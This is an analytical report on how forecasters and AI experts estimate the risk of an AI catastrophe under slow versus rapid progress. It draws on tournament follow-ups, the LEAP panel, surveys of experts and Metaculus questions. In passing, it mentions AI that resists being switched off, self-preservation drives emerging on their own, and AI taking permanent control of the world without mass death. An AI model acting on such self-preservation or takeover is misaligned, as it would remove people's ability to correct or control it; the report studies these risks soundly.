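| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
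|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries enforce a pause in AI capabilities research for at least six months | Concerned | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Concerned | 12% | 10% | 25.8% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

Rosenberg and colleagues caution against reading the forecasts as estimates of an event's effect. They believe that most participants took into account everything they would infer about the world if the event happened, instead of imagining that it happened and all else stayed the same. So although the concerned group's forecasts seem to imply that slowing AI down would remove more than half of the danger, the group may not believe this.

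This makes a large difference for the pause. If countries agreed to stop AI research and enforced the agreement, their governments would evidently be worried about AI and able to cooperate. Participants may have found that far more reassuring than six months of extra time, which could hardly halve a risk spread over most of a century. A collapse in investment would instead suggest that the technology had proved difficult.

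The problem with deadlines also affects the sceptics' forecasts. Many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that a slowdown would make them more confident that truly threatening systems would not arrive by then, but that would not be evidence about what would happen afterwards.

Participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these forecasts, and such quick estimates were unstable. For example, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly or costly disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour.

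### How far slow change explains the sceptics' low numbers

If the sceptics gave low numbers mainly because they expected AI to develop slowly, their forecasts would give little reason to think the risk is low if it develops fast. Some evidence from the XPT supports this explanation. The AI experts' forecast probability of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 6 times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to 8. Superforecasters apparently thought most of the danger lay further in the future.

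The 22 participants in the follow-up showed a similar pattern over a much longer period. They estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
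| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each number is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years and differ mostly about when a catastrophe would come. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". One sceptic, called James in the paper, said that his view of the risk "would be substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

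The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But they expected the changes that followed to be slow, because people would still have to do some essential tasks, robots would lag behind software, and businesses would take a long time to adopt the technology.

A better test is to look at what the sceptics predicted if things moved quickly. Two of the questions described very rapid change:

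| Event | Group | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economic output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | Concerned | 26% | 19.8% |
| | Sceptics | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| The computing power needed for top results in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month, by 2030 | Concerned | 32% | 23.1% |
| | Sceptics | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Rapid change would multiply the sceptics' risk estimate by three to five, a much larger relative increase than the concerned group's, so pace does matter to them. But 0.5% is still only about a fiftieth of the concerned group's 26%. If the sceptics' estimates were low mainly because they expected slow change, assuming rapid change should have brought them much closer to the concerned group's.

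The test is imperfect because a year of explosive growth could come as late as 2070, leaving only three decades for a catastrophe before 2100, and because participants in both groups disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. Even so, slow change seems to explain only part of the sceptics' confidence about this century.

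The rest came from doubts that have little to do with speed. Sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. They forecast a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity by 2100, about ten times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. They saw no strong reason to expect an AI to want people dead, and they trusted societies to react to warning signs.

### Different starting points

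These arguments reflected a broader disagreement about which outcome to assume by default. Sceptics tended to assume humanity would survive and list everything that would have to go wrong for it to die out, while concerned participants often listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. A participant called Teshi labelled the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

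The choice between listing conditions for extinction and listing conditions for survival can determine the risk estimate before anyone looks at the details. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, all five happen about 3% of the time. A sceptic who treats those steps as conditions for extinction gets a 3% risk, while a concerned participant who treats five equally uncertain steps as conditions for survival gets a 97% risk.

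Habits like these probably affect more than AI forecasts. In the XPT, people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which facts about AI alone are unlikely to explain. A person's AI forecast, which limits how much a slower pace could help, may therefore partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

### Do AI experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments?

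Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why people who work in AI disagree about existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds from academic researchers. Only about ten came from AI safety researchers, most recruited through one fellowship programme.

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they were more likely to expect a drive for self-preservation to emerge on its own.

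Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to hold the tool view. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of all respondents, 23% wanted to develop more powerful AI as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not as fast as possible, 42% wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and 7% never wanted it. Respondents were thus split nearly evenly between the two faster options and the two slower ones, much as AI researchers were in the 2023 survey.

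The survey also provides a second test of whether low concern comes from expecting slow change. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and they were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only 0.33, so one answer can account for about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in the other. The belief that AGI is far away had no clear connection with when people wanted it built (a correlation of 0.09).

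Confidence in human control was more closely tied to preferred timing. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Instrumental convergence, a basic concept in that research, is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated or that it will always be possible to turn off a misbehaving AI.

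The first of those correlations is weak, though. At −0.23, it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also be reversed, since someone who is already worried about AI has more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers have to know the terms to do their jobs.

Field also ran a small experiment that gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention AGI or extinction. None clearly changed people's opinions. A few minutes of reading may be too little, though the sceptics who worked with Rosenberg and colleagues barely changed their forecasts even after typically putting in 80 hours and learning to explain the other side's case.

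## Forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress

The questions about slower progress in the tournament's follow-up went to only 22 people. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group, its recurring LEAP panel, to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe both if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow case and 10% in the rapid case.

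### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They chose highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists because policymakers would probably consult such people anyway. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament in at least one year.

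Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had several questions each, and their written explanations averaged 92 words. That is more effort than people put into most surveys, but much less than the 2022 tournament required. The mix of professions probably had little effect on the results, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

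### Two descriptions of 2030

Since its first survey in 2025, the panel has used the same three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reproduces the slow scenario in full.

In that scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves difficult problems in a new way, so nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes respectable short stories but not good novels. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help, and no car can drive itself everywhere.

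In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. It outcompetes any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures on its own.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for those tasks. An ability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's salary for the same working time. The rapid scenario could therefore hold even in a country that banned AI from most jobs.

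### The forecasts

In Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, a catastrophe was an event in which AI directly caused the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported experts' median forecasts under slow and rapid progress. The middle row of the table, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), shows the same panel's forecasts with no scenario assumed.

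| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about pace | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median forecast of the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high. The gap grows from 0.92 percentage points by 2030 to 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100. Each median was calculated separately, so there may be no expert who gave all of these forecasts.

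The 8-point gap is between the two extremes, slow and rapid progress. In 2025, the average expert expected about half of the panel to choose the moderate scenario as the best description of 2030. The forecast risk by 2100 is 5% with no assumption about pace and 2% if progress is slow, so learning that progress will be slow would lower it by 3 points.

The 5% falls between the two groups' forecasts in the 2022 tournament. AI experts there gave the same kind of event a 12% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 2.13%. Many of the tournament's experts came from communities where AI risk is a major concern, whereas LEAP recruited people for their prominence.

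In their written explanations, panellists disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So the 10% under rapid progress is probably an estimate of the danger with some restraint in place, especially after 2030, when the scenario no longer constrains what happens.

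Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster thought this likely, giving it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

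### What the risk from other causes adds

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

These figures allow a rough check on one argument for speed, that advanced AI would protect people from other dangers such as engineered pandemics. Under rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the 15% total leaves 5 points of risk from other causes. With no assumption about pace, the medians were 10% for any cause and 5% for AI, which also leaves 5 points. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, leaving 4.7 points.

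The remainder barely changes, so the typical expert does not seem to expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes this century. But subtracting one median from another is crude, and respondents disagreed about what counts as a separate cause. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. They might attribute an engineered pandemic to AI in the rapid scenario and to biology in the slow one.

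### Catastrophes averted and catastrophes postponed

Like the tournament's forecasts, the panel's stop at 2100, so they do not distinguish preventing a catastrophe from postponing it past the deadline.

Two hypothetical experts, Dana and Ed, each consider 100 equally likely futures. Both expect rapid progress to end in catastrophe in 10 of them, always before 2100. Dana thinks slow progress would give researchers time to make AI safe in 8 of those 10. Ed thinks researchers would never make AI safe in those 10, but that slow progress would delay the catastrophe until the next century in 8 of them.

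| | Rapid: catastrophe by 2100 | Slow: catastrophe by 2100 | Slow: catastrophe after 2100 | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ed | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dana and Ed would both tell the panel 10% and 2%, the same answers as the median expert. But the time-sensitive band contains 8 futures for Dana and none for Ed. Ed may still welcome the delay because several generations would get to live out their lives, but he does not think it ultimately saves humanity from catastrophe.

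The survey's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 suggest that the panel expects slow AI progress to do more than delay every catastrophe by a fixed number of years. The median forecast of catastrophe reaches 1% by 2030 if progress is rapid and by 2050 if it is slow, a lag of 20 years. The rapid forecast reaches 5% by 2050, so if the lag stayed at 20 years, the slow forecast would reach 5% by 2070. But it is only 2% by 2100. On a straight line between the survey's dates, the rapid forecast passes 2% in about 2035, so the lag grows to about 65 years by the end of the century.

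A fixed delay therefore can't explain the answers. Either experts thought slow progress would prevent some catastrophes, as Dana does, or they expected the delay from a slow start to keep growing. The second explanation is plausible because a technology that proves difficult in the 2020s may stay difficult. Asking experts about the risk within, say, 50 years of AI reaching a given level of ability would distinguish the two explanations, since delaying the technology would also delay the deadline.

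### Misuse, accidents and bloodless takeovers

Researchers who want more time usually want it to work on alignment, but the event the panel forecast includes any way AI could directly cause mass death. For example, terrorists could use AI to build a weapon, or an AI system that controls essential infrastructure could make a mistake.

For the smaller harm event, panellists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The list might look quite different for an event that kills 800 million people, but the answers suggest that these forecasters' concerns about AI extend well beyond systems with the wrong goals.

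Extra time helps with misalignment and misuse in different ways. Alignment research might solve misalignment permanently, whereas protection against misuse depends on vaccines, secure software and control over who can use the most dangerous models. Some of the 8-point gap probably reflects these defences, so citing the whole gap as the value of more time for alignment would be a mistake.

The event also excludes some outcomes that many people fear. AI systems could take permanent control of the world without killing a tenth of its population, so an expert who thinks rapid progress makes such a takeover likely could still give the event a low probability.

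### How slow is the slow scenario?

*A major flaw* argues that the slow scenario is not slow, because the AI it describes seems close to AGI, or already AGI. That AI can do half of all day-long programming jobs, match a competent assistant on any well-defined task of up to an hour and produce songs as good as a major label's. Respondents had no option for a future in which AI stagnates, and *A major flaw* warns that they might treat the slowest scenario as the natural lower limit and shift all their expectations upwards. As evidence, it cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress but did not expect robots that could do various household chores until mid-2032.

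One of the panel's organisers replied in the comments below the post that the survey had asked which scenario *best matches* the future, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The organiser said that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions dealt with the extremes. The organiser also mentioned that some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels".

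If the critic is right, the panel compared very capable AI with extremely capable AI. The gap between the forecasts for stagnation and rapid progress would then be wider than 8 points, but by at most 2 points, because the slow-progress forecast is already only 2%.

Progress since then supports the panellists who thought the slow scenario was close to the present. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example of the same error from mathematics. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions, that year. These results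 fit poorly with the slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 rarely solves difficult problems in a new way.

The robots and cars in the slow scenario may still be some way off. But in software and science, anyone reading the forecasts today has to imagine AI in 2030 that is in some respects weaker than AI in 2026. Ordinary technical difficulty could hardly cause that. A war, a financial collapse or a strict international ban might, and these would change the risk in very different ways.

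### Were the scenario percentages probabilities?

A second dispute concerned the chances attached to the scenarios, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Respondents had predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was.

To illustrate the difference, the critic imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted since today. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer 100%, because nearly all volcanologists will agree about whether it happened. The answer therefore reveals almost nothing about how likely that person thought an eruption was.

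The organiser defended the method because it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, but was willing to describe the results more carefully. By December 2025, its report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

Respondents took each scenario as given, so their catastrophe forecasts do not depend on these percentages. But it isn't safe to use the percentages as weights to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one overall risk.

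### Reading the scenarios as evidence

The panel's forecasts of cybercrime show how much experts infer from a scenario beyond the speed of AI itself. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected the following totals:

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
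| If progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2026 are already 24% higher in the rapid scenario, although the year was almost half over when experts answered and the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Since AI in 2030 cannot cause fraud in 2026, experts may have assumed that rapid progress would have effects within months, or they may have concluded that AI was already more dangerous than they had thought. In the second case, part of the difference comes from experts' changed view of present AI, and changing the pace of progress later could not remove that part.

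The same thing presumably happens with catastrophe, which is one reason not to treat 8 points as the benefit of a policy that slows AI. For the 2030 forecast, a catastrophe could even be the cause of slow progress. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 would probably halt AI research, so some futures may count as slow for that reason.

Alexander, who discussed the problem with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a possible remedy. Forecasters could give separate answers for many combinations of circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the one a policy would change. For AI, they might estimate the risk when the technology is easy to build and governments restrain it, and again when it is equally easy to build and nobody restrains it. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for AI forecasting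 systems. Nobody has yet shown that the method works. The institute is testing it on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The difference between the two answers estimates what deliberate effort could achieve, which is closer to what a policymaker needs to know than the difference between LEAP's scenarios. But the study did not vary the pace of AI progress. It also counts financial losses of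 $100 billion as catastrophic, so its probabilities are not comparable with forecasts of mass death.

### What AI models forecast

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its dashboard shows the median forecast of four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size as in LEAP's forecasts. On September 10, the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The 2100 median is more than double the 5% from LEAP's experts, and higher than the experts' forecast under rapid progress.

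The institute tested the effect of pace by asking each model to predict the top score, six months later, on an index of AI capabilities. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

LEAP's experts reacted more strongly. Their median for 2030 more than tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, when they assumed rapid progress. But their scenario, in which AI surpasses the best humans at everything by 2030, is a much larger change than six months of unexpectedly fast improvement. The models' answer may also be unreliable. Alexander reports that AI models the institute tested about a year earlier were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

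### Smaller harms, and the benefits of speed

Experts expected the pace of AI progress to affect cybercrime less than the risk of catastrophe. They forecast 52% higher cybercrime losses in 2031 under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the forecast risk of catastrophe was five times as high. Even under slow progress, they expected cybercrime losses to more than double from their 2025 level, an increase about half as large as the one they forecast under rapid progress.

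Experts also saw some danger to democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about the pace of AI progress, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Experts who gave high forecasts argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

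The next survey, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected large gains from speed:

| | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (2050) | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
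| Life expectancy in the United States (2100) | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also thought rapid progress would raise yearly economic growth in advanced economies from about 2% to 5% by 2050. They did not expect it to make people much more satisfied with their lives.

An extra 8% chance of losing at least a tenth of today's population, or about 800 million people, amounts to roughly 64 million expected deaths by 2100, at a minimum. Rapid progress would save about 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases. At that rate, it would take about 58 years to save 64 million.

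The two totals are close, but both are incomplete. The first counts only the minimum number of deaths in a catastrophe and ignores future generations. The second covers only three diseases and omits the ten extra years of life that Americans would gain. Both also treat a scenario as the cause of the outcomes forecast under it, which is hard to justify. People who accept all of the panel's medians could reasonably prefer different speeds of AI progress, depending on which omitted effects they count.

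### When AI speeds up its own development

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how much automated AI research might speed up AI progress. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress.

The measure of progress was "effective compute", which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency into one number. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress at least three times as fast.

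The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. So the two groups nearly agreed about what would make AI progress accelerate.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed that AI progress had tripled in speed, both groups gave significantly higher probabilities, by similar proportions, but the gap between them remained.

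Forecasters can agree on the proportion by which faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe but disagree widely on how many percentage points it adds. For example, if faster progress doubled everyone's forecast, an expert's would rise by 18 percentage points, from 18% to 36%, while a superforecaster's would rise by only 0.4 points, from 0.4% to 0.8%.

The written explanations suggest why the groups' forecasts still differed. Experts generally assumed that such fast progress would mean AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it would mean AGI, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. The sceptics in the 2023 project had responded similarly to scenarios of rapid change, in that their forecasts rose by multiples but stayed low.

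METR treats its results as only suggestive. It had few participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians substantially. Also, not all of the events are harmful. For example, the world's energy use might double because of an enormous economic boom.

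## Forecasts of risk by the date advanced AI arrives

Dana and Ed, the hypothetical experts who gave LEAP identical numbers, would disagree if asked how likely AGI arriving in a given period is to cause an existential catastrophe. Dana thinks extra time would make AI safer, so her answer falls from 10% for an early arrival to 2% for a late one. Ed thinks extra time would only postpone a catastrophe, so he answers 10% for both.

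LEAP's forecasts stop at 2100, so they cover 70 years of risk from AGI built in 2030 but only 10 from AGI built in 2090. The later AGI would get a lower risk estimate even if it were no safer. The question removes this effect by starting the forecast when AGI arrives, so a lower estimate for a later date must have another cause.

### The 2022 forecasting thread

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, writing as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of two online forums to forecast AI risk for different AGI arrival dates. He knew of many surveys about AI risk or AGI's arrival date, but none that asked how the risk depends on the date. He also gave his own estimates, which he called exploratory. Multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the risk if it does gives that period's contribution to his overall risk estimate.

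| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

The total matches the 50% overall risk Lifland gave before he split it up by arrival date. He says arrival dates matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". If his numbers described the effect of waiting, delaying AGI by one period in every case would lower his overall risk by only about 3 percentage points, to 47.35%.

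He divides the 50% chance of success into three routes. In the first, which he gives 10%, alignment turns out not to be very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, so extra time makes little difference.

Lifland gives 20% to a route in which researchers solve alignment through difficult technical work, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones, but without much help from governments. He thinks extra time helps this route most, because it allows more research and lets the field of AI safety grow. But he is unsure how much it helps, since a later arrival might leave researchers less time with powerful systems.

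The last 20% goes to a route that needs both hard technical work and strong coordination to slow AI down, so that researchers can spend a long time with systems advanced enough to be useful but too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland isn't sure that a later arrival of AGI would help this route, because by then the leading developers might be people who care nothing about alignment, which would make coordination harder. He guesses that the effect is slightly positive, because a later arrival probably comes with more "warning shots", accidents that alert people to the danger without destroying them.

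### What other participants answered

Each period received between 40 and 43 votes. The table shows the medians, calculated from the individual votes, and the answers of four participants. Katja Grace led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and "sbowman" is a username.

| | Before 2025 | 2025–2029 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2059 | 2060 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median vote | 87% | 74.5% | 65% | 46% | 34% |
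| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Katja Grace | no answer | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |

Kokotajlo voted twice because he didn't realise that the two forums shared a poll, and at least one other person seems to have done the same. Removing the duplicates changes no median by more than three points.

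The high medians are unsurprising, because the respondents chose to answer a question about AI catastrophe on forums where many readers worry about it. The decline in risk with later arrival dates is more interesting, because most respondents forecast it despite disagreeing enormously about the level of risk. From arrival in the late 2020s to arrival in 2060 or later, Greenblatt's forecast falls by about half, or 25 percentage points. Grace's falls by two-thirds, but that is only 8 points because it starts much lower.

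A participant called Habryka gave a forecast that fell only from 92% for arrival before 2025 to 87% for arrival between 2040 and 2059. Two participants' forecasts rose. sbowman's tripled between the 2030s and the last period, and matthew.vandermerwe's went from 28% for the earliest period to 63% for the latest. If these two were considering the effects of delay, they believe it increases the risk overall. They may instead have thought that a late arrival would be a sign of some other trouble.

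### The Metaculus question

In October 2022, a few weeks after the thread began, Metaculus opened a version of the same question. By November 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) showed the following numbers:

| AGI arrives | Risk |
|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 15% |

The catastrophe in question appears to be AGI killing more than 95% of humanity, a far higher threshold than LEAP's tenth.

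The last three numbers look like real community forecasts, since an online form is unlikely to default to 28% for one period and 16% for the next. They also change over time. In July 2025, Dickens (2025) reported in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* that the answers ranged from 50% down to 9.3%, so the lowest one rose by more than half in about four months. The 50% is less clearly a real forecast, because Metaculus also showed exactly 50% for arrival before 2025, and an untouched slider would probably sit at 50%.

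A shift that large suggests that there were few forecasters or that they had no firm view. A similar Metaculus question, on when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity, had 71 forecasters, so the numbers in the table may come from a few dozen people.

Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that nearly all the benefit of a later arrival comes before the middle of the century. The risk falls by almost 3 percentage points a year between the midpoints of the first two periods, mid-2027 and 2035. It then falls by 0.8 points a year until 2050 and barely falls after that. If the 50% is only a placeholder, the steepest part of the decline disappears, leaving a 12-point drop between the 2030s and mid-century.

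Another Metaculus question that starts from the arrival of AGI got a much lower forecast, 2%. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers only complete extinction within the first five years, and both restrictions should lower the forecast. It is still hard to see how the same group of people could believe both 2% and 28% unless they expect a catastrophe to take much longer than five years or to leave some people alive.

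### Other dangers grow during a delay

A forecaster can believe that advanced AI would be safer if it arrived later and still want it soon, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese combines the two effects using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once, when people do something dangerous for the first time.

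McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk, meaning that once it exists, either it has caused a catastrophe or it is aligned and powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He picked that number to fall between two others. He thinks the risk could be 90% or more with no alignment research at all, while the philosopher Toby Ord estimated 10% for this century, assuming that people would put serious effort into safety before the technology arrived.

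His guess that each year of research removes about one percentage point of risk amounts to guessing that alignment research takes about 50 years to reduce the risk to about 1 in 1,000, the level at which he considers the problem solved. He expects diminishing returns as people use up the easy ideas, but he also expects more researchers to join and their experiments to become more relevant as AI comes to resemble the systems that matter. He assumes these effects roughly cancel out, so that the risk falls by the same amount each year.

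If *A* is the risk from AI when it arrives and *B* is the chance that something else has destroyed humanity first, then

*total risk = B + (1 − B) × A.*

For *B*, McAleese uses Ord's estimates. State risks, including nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 0.3% a century. Step risks from new technologies other than AI add up to about 8%: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other technologies. The table applies the formula to these inputs and, as a simplification, spreads the 8% evenly over the century.

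| Delay from 2022 | Risk from AI on arrival | Total, with state risks only | Total, with other new technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 30% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 8.8% |

With these inputs, the best delay is about 50 years. Until then, each year of waiting reduces AI risk by one percentage point and adds less than a tenth of a point of other risk. After that, alignment research brings no further benefit, and the other risks keep growing. McAleese thinks that if humanity faced only state risks, it could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much danger.

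McAleese sounds less confident about delay than this because he compares totals for the century, 8% for the other technologies and Ord's 10% for AI. The yearly rates matter more for a decision about delay, but they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. For someone who puts AI's initial risk at 10% and expects a solution in 50 years, each year of waiting lowers that risk by only 0.2 percentage points, about twice what the other risks add. The timing of the other risks matters too. If all the risk from engineered pandemics fell within the same three years, it would exceed one percentage point a year, and an aligned superintelligence that arrived just beforehand would be very valuable.

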